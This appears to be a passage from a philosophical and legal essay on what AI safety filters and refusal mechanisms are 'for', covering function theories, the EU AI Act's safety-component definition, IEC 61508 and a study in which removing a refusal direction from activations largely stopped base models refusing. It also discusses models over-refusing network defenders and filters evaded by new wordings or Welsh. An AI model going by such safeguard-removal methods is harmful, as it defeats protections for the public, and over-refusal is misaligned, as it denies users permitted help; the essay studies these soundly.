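Millikan can reply to the objection about new devices. She holds that a conscious intention has a proper function that matches its content, and that a device built to carry out the intention can derive its own function from that one. So the filter can have a function on Monday morning, because its designers intended it to block weapons requests. Here her theory and the ICE theory both rely on what people intended. The main difference is that her rough definition doesn't require the designers to have good evidence.

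That difference matters if the tests were poor. If the designers tried the filter on only fifty requests, all of which they had also used to train it, they would have no good reason to believe that it recognises new requests. On the ICE theory, they couldn't justifiably say that blocking weapons requests is its function, even if they sincerely intended it to be. This strictness is attractive for safety components because the vendor must show evidence before claiming a function.

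Artiga points out that we ascribe functions to things that have never been able to perform them. Even a sceptic can say that an amulet is for warding off the evil eye. Similarly, we want to say that a sham filter is supposed to block weapons requests and can't. If we refused to ascribe any function to the filter because it can't block them, we couldn't say what it was failing to do. An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording what the vendor says the filter is for separately from the evidence that it can do it.

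On this theory, a broken thing can keep its function because a justified belief about what it can do may be false. De Ridder imagines a phone from which a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone. Its owner still has good reason to think it can carry a conversation, so the phone keeps its function. But once he finds out, he no longer believes this, and condition I is not met. De Ridder therefore suggests changing the condition so that the person may believe either that the thing has the capacity or that it should have it. With this change, engineers who discover that a bad update has disabled the filter can still say what the filter is for.

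Users can also give an artifact a new function. Houkes and Vermaas count people as designers if they work out a new way to use a telephone, such as listening in on a sleeping child. Similarly, a teacher who notices that the weapons filter blocks chemistry questions might switch it on during chemistry exams for that reason. Blocking chemistry questions is then a function of the filter relative to the teacher's plan, though not the function its makers gave it. Blocking a question that would be an error at other times may therefore be a success during the exam.

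### Can a single copy of a program break?

On the account so far, a filter can malfunction much as a heart or a phone can. *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) argues that software is different and divides malfunctions into two kinds.

A particular artifact *dysfunctions* if it is less reliable or less effective than we can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes fails to start the car. A cracked windshield wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks.

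An artifact *misfunctions* if it can do its job but has an unwanted side effect that comparable artifacts don't have and that gives us a reason not to use it. Some film cameras took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user. A whole type of artifact can also misfunction. The makers of one kitchen range left out a heat shield, so every range of that type tended to scorch the floor.

The comparison is needed because some side effects can't yet be avoided. Petrol cars pollute, but we don't call them all defective, because we can't yet get the same service without pollution at a similar cost. Floridi and colleagues expect this judgement to change as cleaner cars become available. We can judge blocked homework questions in the same way. If a similar filter catches as many weapons requests as the original but blocks only 300 homework questions a week instead of about 1,000, the original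 filter misfunctions. If no available filter does better, the blocked questions are more like the pollution from petrol cars.

Floridi and colleagues treat "without burning the user" as a constraint on how a camera should do its job, not as part of its function. They argue that otherwise we would have to add every other harm a camera shouldn't cause, and the list would never end. This argument works less well for a filter. A program that blocked every message would stop all weapons requests, but it would fail as a filter because it wouldn't sort requests at all. Letting homework requests through seems to be part of what a filter is for.

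Floridi and colleagues' main claim is that a single copy of a program can't dysfunction. A brake pad wears down with use, so one car's brakes can become worse than those of another car of the same model. Copies of a program contain the same instructions and don't wear down when they run, so if one copy is less reliable than another, the fault is in the computer. If a disk error made one of a thousand copies of a filter fail, Floridi and colleagues would therefore say that the disk is broken, not the filter.

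They deal with other apparent exceptions similarly. Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them. Each copy adds correctly, and the mistake is in the design. If the program is correct but the compiler mistranslates it into machine instructions, the fault is in the compiler.

On this view, single copies of a program can't misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare them with. In 2008 an update to the game *EVE Online* used a file with the same name as one that Windows needed to start, and thousands of computers wouldn't start. The failures happened on individual machines, but every copy of the update contained the mistake. At most, a type of software can misfunction compared with another possible type that does the same job without the side effect.

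### A filter that misses everything in Welsh

Suppose a school in Wales discovers that its filter never blocks weapons requests written in Welsh. The vendor runs a thousand copies of this filter, and every copy misses the same requests. No copy is less reliable than the others, so none dysfunctions under Floridi and colleagues' definition. The filter has a faulty design, perhaps because its training data contained no Welsh.

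To fix this, the vendor has to change the filter and then replace all thousand copies, because restarting the school's copy or swapping it for another won't help. Extra copies don't provide a backup either. If two brakes each fail independently on one day in a hundred, both will fail on one day in 10,000. But if a filter misses 10% of weapons requests, and each request has to pass through two identical copies, the pair will still miss 10%. Two different filters that each missed 10% would together miss 1% if their misses were independent.

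We can still say that each copy fails to do what it is for. On the ICE theory, the vendor may have had good but misleading evidence that the filter worked in all the languages its manual lists. On Millikan's account, a device can be unable to perform its function without being damaged. So a vendor who replies that a copy isn't broken hasn't answered the complaint that it doesn't do its job.

Floridi and colleagues sometimes encourage this confusion, as when they write that, strictly, we should evaluate a copy of the faulty multiplication program as a program for addition. The filter is also perfect by that standard, since it gives Welsh requests exactly the scores its program computes. Meeting the standard shows that the filter is faithful to its design, but the school wanted to know whether the design meets the specification. Floridi and colleagues also accept that a design can fail to meet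 its specification, and they blame the designers when it does.

### How far does the claim hold?

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reject two assumptions behind the argument. The first, "complete control", is that engineers fully determine what a machine does by writing its software. The second, "self-containedness", is that software is a separate unit whose behaviour doesn't depend on what other people do to create and run it. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that many people's activities affect how it runs. Its performance can therefore vary even without hardware failure or design error.

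Filters give some support to this reply. Suppose each of the thousand copies must score a request within a tenth of a second, and the system lets the request through if the score comes late. On a busy server, the filter will miss requests that an identical copy on a quiet server catches. The hardware is working, and the filter's design may be good for the traffic its designers expected. Copies can also differ if a customer changes the threshold or installs a different version of a program the filter relies on.

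Floridi and colleagues could answer that someone also designed the time limit and the settings, and did so badly. But this answer could apply to almost any failure, so it would tell us little about where to look or whom to hold responsible. De Haas (2025) writes in a short summary, also called *Can't software malfunction?*, that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed, why, and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

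Trained filters also make it harder to say what counts as the design. The engineers chose the training data and the training method, and both may have been reasonable, but nobody chose the individual weights that give Welsh requests low scores. The argument about copies still holds, because every copy has the same weights. But "faulty design" must then cover the weights that training produced as well as the engineers' decisions.

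A filter can also get worse without changing. If attackers learn new wordings, a filter that caught 90% of weapons requests in January may catch 60% in June. Every copy declines equally, so none is dysfunctional compared with the others. The designers may not have made a mistake either, since the new wordings didn't exist in January. The filter is most like a lock that was good until burglars invented a new tool. The owner has to replace the lock even though it isn't broken and its maker did nothing wrong.

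These cases limit the claim about software, but they don't affect the Welsh example. An engineer can check by sending the same Welsh requests to several copies of the filter with the same settings, on servers that aren't busy. If every copy misses them, the fault is in what the copies share. If only some do, the engineer should look at the servers and settings before retraining the filter.

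## How do law and safety engineering define a safety function?

European Union law uses both notions of function in a single definition. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts extra duties on some AI systems because they are "safety components", a term that Article 3(14) defines. In the original wording of 2024, a component of a product or of an AI system was a safety component if it met either of two conditions:

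- it "fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system"; or
- its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

The 2024 text did not define "safety function". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, keeps both conditions and explains the first. A component now fulfils a safety function if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to the health and safety of people or property.

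In a recital (a numbered paragraph before the articles of an EU law), the legislators explained that they found the old definition too unclear for providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own names. They also feared it would class more systems as high-risk than the risks justified. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the change is meant to keep AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance from automatically bringing high-risk duties if their failure poses no danger.

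### Purpose and consequences

The first condition concerns the system's intended purpose. According to the recital, the provider determines this purpose, and building the system into a regulated product doesn't by itself give it a safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that the evidence for this purpose is in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales material. The condition is close to what Houkes and Vermaas require, since the provider has to pass the plan on to others, but the provider doesn't need good evidence that the plan will work.

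Under the amended text, therefore, a filter intended to catch dangerous requests fulfils a safety function even if it never catches anything, which is not how we normally use "fulfils". Under the original wording, a lawyer could have argued that a formatting rule fulfils a safety function because it happens to stop a common attack. The amendment rules this out, so the rule can now be a safety component only under the second condition.

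The second condition depends on what would happen if the part failed, which depends in turn on the system around it. The Commission's draft calls the first condition "intent based" and the second "consequences and risk based", and notes that a provider has less control over the second. One of its examples is an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety function, but the AI system is still a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure could cause carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. An AI system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would only mean a cold house or a higher bill. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the same reasoning covers systems that time lift doors, keep vehicles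 in lane and control agricultural spraying.

This resembles Cummins's account, but the legal condition concerns the danger when a part fails, whereas a causal-role function is what the part contributes when it works. The two can differ when a system has a backup. Suppose two different filters check every request and catch the same dangerous ones. Both contribute to the system's capacity to withhold help with weapons, but if one fails, the other still blocks the requests, so neither failure alone endangers anyone. The definition doesn't specify whether to consider the failures together, and it would be strange if adding a second good filter meant that neither met the condition.

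The second condition also needs a standard for failure. Failures in the Commission's draft include false negatives, false positives, lost availability, late outputs and performance that drifts over time. Whether an output is a false negative depends on what the part was supposed to detect, so purpose matters here too. That purpose needn't concern safety, as the gas appliance shows. On this list, the filter that missed every weapons request in Welsh failed, even though each copy ran exactly as built. Legally, it doesn't matter whether Floridi and colleagues are right that a single copy of a program can't dysfunction.

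### The exclusion for convenience and its exception

The amendment also added paragraphs to Article 6, which sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the official text. Under Article 6(1a), an AI system is not a safety component if it is "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of things such as convenience, quality control, automation and performance optimisation. Under Article 6(1b), however, an AI system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety".

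The exclusion refers to how people use a system, whereas the recital refers to what the provider intends it to do. Suppose a provider sells a reminder program as a convenience, and nurses begin to rely on it for insulin doses. The nurses no longer use it solely for convenience, although the provider still intends it only for that. Without the exclusion, the program is a safety component only if it meets one of the two conditions in Article 3(14). It might meet the second, since a missed reminder could now harm a patient.

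Article 6(1b) mostly repeats the second condition of the definition. Article 6(1a) excludes only "non-safety related" uses, so its exclusion arguably never covered a dangerous optimiser. Article 6(1b) settles the point for dangers to people, but is less clear about property, which Article 3(14) mentions and Article 6(1b) doesn't. Suppose an optimiser runs an unstaffed warehouse where a failure could crush goods but not people. It meets the second condition, and whether Article 6(1a) excludes it depends on whether damage to goods is "safety related".

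The drafting history doesn't resolve this. A recital in the compromise text of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) tied the safety function only to risks to persons. The final recital adds property, but no recital explains Article 6(1b). The recital on the safety function introduces its account with "First", but no second point follows.

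The amended definition took effect on 27 July 2026 because it is in Chapter I of the Act, which already applies. The classification rules in Article 6, which is in Chapter III, apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives only the 2028 date for the new paragraphs. That seems incomplete, because Article 6(1a) applies "for the purposes of this Regulation", and Annex III also uses the term "safety component" in its entry on critical infrastructure.

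### A route optimiser

Suppose a company sells an AI system that plans routes for delivery vans. In its manual and advertisements, the company promises lower fuel bills and never mentions safety.

In one version, the system suggests a route and a human driver decides whether to follow it. A bad suggestion wastes time and fuel. The system doesn't meet the first condition, because its intended purpose isn't to reduce risk. It probably doesn't meet the second either, because the Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger. Article 6(1a) confirms that it isn't a safety component.

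In another version, a self-driving van follows the planned route and nothing else in the van checks the direction of traffic, so a fault could send it the wrong way down a motorway. The system's purpose is still to save fuel, but it now meets the second condition, and Article 6(1b) rules out the exclusion for optimisation. If engineers added a reliable check that stopped the van before it entered a road the wrong way, the optimiser might no longer be a safety component, even though its code had not changed.

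Under Article 6(1), the optimiser that meets the definition is high-risk only if the self-driving van also falls under one of the product laws listed in Annex I and requires a third-party conformity assessment. This assessment is an independent check before sale. Annex I covers motor vehicles, and new types of vehicle need official approval, so the optimiser would probably be high-risk.

Even then, most of the Act's high-risk duties wouldn't apply directly, because vehicle laws are in Section B of Annex I. The legislators left the detailed requirements for vehicles to those laws, which are to include corresponding rules later. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same section, so an optimiser in a factory robot would be in a similar position.

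Article 6(1) itself also raises a difficulty, because it covers an AI system "intended to be used as a safety component", and the van company never intended the optimiser to be one. On a narrow reading, the provider must intend the system to serve safety, and the second condition would then have almost no effect in Article 6(1). On a wider reading, the provider need only intend the system to be used in the van, where it is in fact a safety component. The gas appliance example supports the wider reading, and so does Article 6(1b), which would serve little purpose on the narrow reading.

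The Commission published its draft in May 2026, before the amendment became law, so the draft explains the original wording. The Commission's companion document, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A filter against dangerous advice

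Suppose a company adds a filter to a general chatbot to stop it from telling people to mix cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when combined. The documentation states this purpose. The filter is a component of an AI system, and its intended purpose is to prevent risks to health, so it meets the first condition whether or not it works.

Whether the filter also meets the second depends on the rest of the chatbot. A failure of the filter endangers people if the model would give the dangerous advice without it, but may not if the model would decline anyway. The filter could also do harm by blocking too much, for example by withholding first-aid advice from someone who has already breathed the gas. The Commission's draft counts false positives as failures, so an evaluator would have to look at both kinds of error.

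The filter is still probably not high-risk, because a general chatbot isn't normally a product under the laws in Annex I, and giving household advice isn't one of the uses in Annex III. If a company used the chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot could be high-risk because of that use, whatever filter it had. If a manufacturer put the chatbot and its filter in a talking toy, Article 6(1) could apply, because Annex I includes toys. Mondaq reports that, on the Commission's reading, a manufacturer can't avoid the classification just by choosing to do its own check of the toy under an approved standard.

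The definition is harder to apply to a refusal mechanism, because the mechanism isn't separate from the rest of the model. Article 3(14) refers to a "component" but doesn't specify how separate a component has to be.

The Act requires some safeguards to work, whether or not they are safety components. From 2 December 2026, the amended Article 5 prohibits AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban can cover a general image generator not intended for this use. It applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards that reliably prevent them. The recitals list refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and count safeguards as adequate if they reflect the state of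 the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. A provider therefore can't meet this test just by showing that a filter is intended to block them.

### A safety function with a required reliability

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems that use electronics and software, treats a safety function as something intended to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular hazard arises. Like the EU's first condition, this defines the function by its purpose, but it ties that purpose to a specific hazard. The standard also requires engineers to specify how reliably the system must carry out the function, which they usually do before they build anything.

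Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would rise to a dangerous level once every ten years, and the engineers can tolerate one burst tank in 5,000 years. They specify that a valve must close when the pressure passes a certain limit. To meet that target, the valve can fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. IEC 61508 groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels. This valve needs level 2, which covers failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 100. Level 4, the strictest, allows at most one failure in 10,000.

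For functions needed more than once a year, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour instead, and even level 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The school chatbot's filter in the earlier example missed one of the ten weapons requests it received each week. If we count each miss as a dangerous failure, the filter fails about 600 times as often as level 1 allows. The comparison is rough because the model may decline a request the filter misses, and attackers can choose wordings they expect to get through.

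IEC 61508 treats software failures as systematic rather than random, meaning that the same input under the same conditions produces the same failure every time. The standard therefore prescribes methods for developing and checking software, which get stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Engineers can apply these methods to the program around a trained filter, but the filter's millions of weights are harder to review because they were set by training rather than written by a programmer.

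### Accidents without a broken part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system and that reliable parts don't guarantee it. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. In the most probable explanation, the landing legs unfolded during the descent and their sensors briefly gave a false signal of contact with the ground, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its requirements allowed, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Neither the legs nor the software had broken, but the designers had failed to plan for how the two would interact.

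The same thing can happen with a chatbot. Suppose a vendor promises only that its filter will catch nine in ten weapons requests in English, and a separate program is meant to translate Welsh messages into English. Both work as specified, but the company that builds the chatbot puts the filter before the translator. A Welsh request for a weapon passes through the filter, the translator turns it into English, and the model answers it. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the problem.

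Whether the EU definition covers this case depends on what "failure" means. If a part fails only when it doesn't meet its own specification, nothing failed here. The Commission's draft is broader, counting false negatives as failures and listing an unforeseen input data format as one possible cause. It also requires assessing a safety component as part of the product's overall safety. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the draft sometimes treats several linked AI systems as one for classification, to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up.

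Leveson still gives parts a safety role. In her method, engineers first work out what the whole system must never do, then decide which parts or people will enforce each limit. For the chatbot, one limit might be that no request reaches the model until the filter has checked it in a language the filter can handle. The company can meet this limit by placing the filter after the translator, without changing either program.

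## Does training give a refusal mechanism a purpose?

Safety training produces a refusal mechanism without anyone building it as a separate part, so engineers can't write down beforehand what it must do, as they can for a valve or a filter. The developers' intentions may still give it a design function. If training counts as selection, the mechanism also has a selected-effect function, but we still have to determine what training selected it for.

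### One step of training

The usual training procedure is gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the developers want. Suppose the developers pair a question about nerve agents with the reply "I can't help with that." If the model gives this reply a low probability, the loss is high. For each weight *w*, the procedure works out how the loss *L* would change if the weight went up slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

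*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. If the weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. The procedure updates all the weights at once, then repeats this with new examples, often many thousands of times.

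### The case for calling it selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training "a form of artificial selection". Traits that help animals reproduce tend to persist, and so do arrangements of weights that reduce a model's errors. On their view, an arrangement's function depends on what it did to reduce those errors. They ask whether language models represent the world, but their argument also applies to refusals.

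Each training step changes nearly every weight, but a pattern across many weights can last. If a later step weakens the pattern behind refusals, the loss on the next dangerous question goes up, and the procedure strengthens the pattern again. Many developers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so a pattern that does nothing to lower the loss gradually fades. This resembles Garson's example of the developing brain, which keeps some connections and loses others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that Garson wanted to loosen the notion of selection so that cases like the brain's would count even though nothing in them copies itself.

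Animal learning provides another comparison. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, argues that some learning gives an animal's behavior new functions. On his account, the behavior must recur and vary, and the surroundings must make some variants recur more than others. Suppose a rat presses a lever by chance while a light is on, and food appears. After several rewards, the rat presses the lever whenever the light comes on. Pressing the lever now has a function, because the rat tried various actions and the food made this one more frequent. But a lion cub can learn to hunt by watching older lions, before it has made any attempts that could succeed or fail. Artiga accepts that this kind of learning isn't selection.

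Artiga's claims don't cover artifacts, but the difference between the rat and the cub is useful here because developers train refusals in two ways. One is to show the model written refusals and make it more likely to produce them. The model is like the cub in this case, since it needn't have refused anything itself. The other is to have the model write several answers to each question, have people or another program score them, and make the high-scoring kinds more likely. This is much closer to the rat's learning, because the model produces different answers and the scores determine which kinds recur. The case for selection is therefore stronger when developers train with rewards than with written examples, even if gradient descent changes the weights in both.

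### Nothing loses, and the changes aren't random

Natural selection acts on existing variants, whereas a step of gradient descent replaces one set of weights with another without any alternatives being tried. Garson's theory requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and a single set of weights doesn't look like one.

The population may be inside the model. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a new model's random starting weights as a large stock of variation, in which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns and weakens the others. Patterns within a model do affect one another, because once one has lowered the loss, there is less left for the others to reduce. But random weights are unlikely to contain anything that recognises a request for a weapon, so training presumably has to build most of a refusal mechanism rather than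 just select it.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs no population. He requires that a system's features vary randomly, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state last about as long as the states just before it, so that improvements can build up. His example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, this single lock, which has no offspring, reaches the phrase in about ten minutes at most.

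Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, but they fit awkwardly with his first condition, because gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight rather than varying the weights randomly.

Gradient descent differs less from random variation than it seems to. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analyse a procedure that changes all the weights of a single network by small random amounts. It keeps any change that doesn't raise the loss. It may also keep a change that does, but the more the loss rises, the more likely the procedure is to restore the old weights. They prove that as the random changes get smaller, the average path of the weights over many runs becomes the same as under gradient descent.

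Goldstein and Levinstein also concede that gradient descent is directed, but they think this is irrelevant. They argue that natural selection and training both give a clear sense of a goal and of what counts as pursuing it normally. They seem right that direction is irrelevant. When a company tries five filters and keeps two, it selects among them even though engineers designed all five on purpose, because where a filter came from is a separate question from why it was kept.

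The objection that gradient descent discards no alternatives is harder to dismiss. The random procedure reaches about the same weights by trying changes and rejecting some of them. If a theory defines function by history, that difference still matters even though the results match. On these theories, an exact double of a person that formed by chance would have a heart with no function.

But a refusal mechanism can get a history-based function in other ways. Developers usually save many versions of a model during training and test them. If they save twenty and release the one that declines the most weapons requests without declining requests for homework help, they have selected among real alternatives. Millikan's notion of a derived function doesn't require such selection, since a new model's refusal mechanism could inherit its function from the training program, just as a new filter could.

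### What is a toad's prey detector for?

Even if training is selection, we still need to know what it selects for. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar question involving frogs and toads. These animals snap at anything small, dark and moving, and such things are often food where they live. Philosophers disagree about whether the detector in their visual system is for detecting small, dark, moving things or for detecting food.

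Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's snapping is for catching flies or for catching small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond were flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving, a frog that snapped at flies would do exactly as well as one that snapped at small, dark, moving things. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which borrows ideas from this debate to interpret AI systems, raises the same objection.

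The standard reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for throbbing. This doesn't decide the frog's case because, as Neander pointed out, both features mattered. The detector responded to something small and dark, which helped the frog catch it, and eating it helped the frog survive and breed.

Neander argues that natural selection can favor a detector only for responding to things it does respond to. A frog's eyes can't detect nutrition, so the detector is for detecting small, dark, moving things. Millikan looks instead at what the rest of the frog needs the detector's signal to indicate, which is food.

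### Three things a refusal could be for

A refusal mechanism might have the function of preventing harm, of refusing what labellers marked as harmful in the training examples, or just of producing refusal phrases. Suppose labellers marked a network defender's question as harmful because it contained the word "exploit". Refusing the defender is a failure if the mechanism is for preventing harm, but a success if it is for refusing what labellers marked. If the model writes "I can't help with that" and then gives a full recipe for a nerve agent, the mechanism has succeeded only if its function is to produce refusal phrases.

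The case for calling harm prevention a selected-effect function is weaker here than the case for food in the frog example. Frogs ate the flies, so food was among the causes of selection. During training, the model's answers normally go to a scoring program or a rater, not to someone who might build a weapon. No refusal lowered the loss by keeping anybody safe. Harm affected training only through the judgements developers made when choosing what to train for and labellers made when marking examples. Preventing harm could still become a selected-effect function if the company keeps the mechanism in its next model because refusals have prevented harm in use.

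Refusal phrases lowered the loss only when they followed questions that labellers had marked. Training data usually also include harmless questions with helpful answers, and a model that refused those would have a higher loss. If developers instead scored answers with a program that looks only for an opening such as "I can't", training would not favor a real refusal over the same phrase followed by the recipe.

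The remaining candidate is refusing what labellers marked as harmful, which fits ordinary safety training best. But it also faces Fodor's problem. Suppose labellers marked 5,000 of the 10,000 questions in a training set as harmful. Every marked question contains at least one of fifty alarming words, and no unmarked question contains any. A model that reacts to the words would then get the same loss as a model that reacts to what made the labellers mark the questions. The developers could distinguish the two models by adding a few hundred harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a frozen computer program.

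If they don't, Neander's approach requires finding out what the mechanism responded to during training. If it responded to the alarming words, then training strengthened it for doing that, even though everyone involved was thinking about harm. Campbell's finding that models refused defenders more often when their requests contained such words fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because those requests may also differ in other ways.

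### When the intention and the training signal disagree

The developers' intention and the training signal can therefore support different answers about what a refusal mechanism is for. The developers may have intended the model to help everyone except attackers. But if their labellers marked most questions about exploits as harmful, training strengthened a tendency to refuse defenders too. When the mechanism refuses a defender, it fails to perform its design function but performs its selected-effect function.

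Artiga describes a similar case in animals. A mouse gets sick from eating blackberries spoiled by acid rain and avoids blackberries from then on, although they are the most nutritious fruit in its diet. Its learning mechanism has followed its rule, which is to avoid anything that smells like what made the mouse sick. That rule exists because it usually keeps mice away from poison, but here it keeps the mouse away from good food. The same description suits a model that learned to refuse defenders from mislabeled examples. The learning procedure worked normally, so the developers should correct the examples.

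Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, propose a rule for conflicts between design and history. They call an AI system trustworthy if it has a strong enough disposition to do what its functions require. These can be design functions, etiological functions or both. A knife has both, since its maker designed it to cut and it exists partly because earlier knives cut.

Simion and Kelp's main example is an AI system for diagnosing cancer whose design leaves it unable to recognise common tumours. The system does everything its designers planned, but they say it still malfunctions, because recognising tumours is part of why cancer-diagnosing systems continue to exist. They hold that the etiological standard overrides the design standard when the two kinds of function set different standards, because doing the job reliably comes first and later designs tend to adopt whatever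 does it.

This rule would help if a developer's plan left out nerve agents. The refusal mechanism would still be supposed to decline requests about them, provided that companies have kept refusal mechanisms because they stop dangerous requests. But companies may have kept them mainly because refusals prevent embarrassing headlines. Simion and Kelp's rule would then let that purpose override the developers' intention to prevent harm, and refusing a network defender could count as working properly. In the cancer example, the history is the better guide to a goal that the designers also intended. This doesn't justify preferring the history when it served a different goal.

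The history in their account is also one of successive products, not successive updates to a model's weights. A refusal mechanism could have one function because of how its model was trained and a different one because of why companies keep such mechanisms.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks the account handles the cancer example elegantly, because that system acquires a representational function. He doubts that the account extends easily to AI systems whose etiological functions aren't representational, and argues that it would count too many of them as untrustworthy. A refusal mechanism is hard to classify this way, because it has to represent requests correctly to tell dangerous ones from harmless ones, but its function is to decline. Simion and Kelp defended their account in a joint reply to Carter and three other commentators.

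### Refusals before safety training

A 2024 experiment shows that safety training doesn't always create the refusal mechanism, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. Researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns them into chatbots. They also tested a chat model built on each one with the same instructions. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat models refused 90%.

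The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They measured refusal phrases, which are not quite the same as withheld help. The models were also small by today's standards, with half a billion to nine billion weights.

The researchers then tested whether base and chat models refuse by the same mechanism. Earlier work had traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activations. In two of the families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, removing this direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals, and adding it made the base model refuse more. Both interventions worked whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. This suggests that chat training strengthened an existing mechanism.

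The third family, LLaMA 1, gave a less clear result. The base model refused about half of the instructions, but its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. Adding the base model's direction often made it respond that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, but removing the direction didn't stop it from refusing. Vicuna stopped refusing when the researchers removed the direction they had found in Vicuna itself, but not when they removed the one from the base model. Chat training seems to have added a mechanism or greatly changed the old one. However, the base model may have been too weak for a clear test, since it sometimes only repeated the instruction.

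Critics objected that some of these base models may have already learned from chatbots. Qwen's developers reported using earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data for Qwen 2 and adding examples of following instructions. They may have done the same for its predecessor, Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data. Both families also appeared after ChatGPT, whose answers people had copied widely across the web.

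This objection is much weaker for LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data come from before ChatGPT. The researchers also tested Pythia, another base model trained on an older dataset, and it refused 13% of the instructions. When they began the prompt with a description of a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims that it lacked the ability to help. Qi and colleagues independently reported in 2024 that the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 1 also refuse.

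Base models probably refuse because they predict what comes next in a text. People on the web often write that they're sorry but can't help, and a polite assistant in a dialogue is likely to turn down a horrible request. Chatbot answers in the training data would make refusals more common, but they don't seem necessary.

Refusal may be spread over several directions, so a match in one of them is good evidence that a base model and its chat version share part of a mechanism, but it doesn't prove that they share all of it.

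### New, maintained or co-opted?

Penguin flippers are wings that selection came to favor for swimming. Biologists call it co-option when an old structure takes on a new function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Neander and the philosopher Alex Rosenberg handle such cases. They divide a trait's line of descent wherever selection for some effect starts or stops, and the trait's function depends on which segment it belongs to.

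We can divide a model's training in the same way, if we grant that training is selection. During pretraining, a mechanism that made "I can't help" more likely after a horrible request lowered the loss because the texts contained refusals at such points, so its function was to predict them. During safety training, the same mechanism lowered the loss because labellers had marked the request. If the pretraining data contained no chatbot answers, the Qwen and Gemma mechanisms look co-opted. Finding the same direction before and after safety training doesn't count against this, because a structure can persist when its function changes, as a penguin's flipper has much the same bones as a flying bird's wing.

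If the pretraining data did contain chatbot answers, refusing may have been the mechanism's function from the start. Suppose a company puts an older model's refusals into the data so that the new model will decline the same requests. On Millikan's account, the new refusals are copies of the earlier ones, and they exist partly because the earlier ones did their job. Safety training would then maintain a function the mechanism already had. This is less plausible for refusals that reached the data by accident. People often post a chatbot's refusal because they find it silly, and a copy made for that reason doesn't inherit the function of stopping dangerous requests.

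LLaMA 1 is the best candidate for a newly selected mechanism, since removing the base model's refusal direction didn't stop Vicuna, its chat-tuned version, from refusing. Even so, chat training may have built the new mechanism partly from components the base model already had, and the experiment can't show how much.

The design function depends much less on this history. If developers find that a base model already refuses some requests, they can test that tendency and rely on it as a safeguard, much as the local people in Cummins's example used a fallen stone to tell the time.

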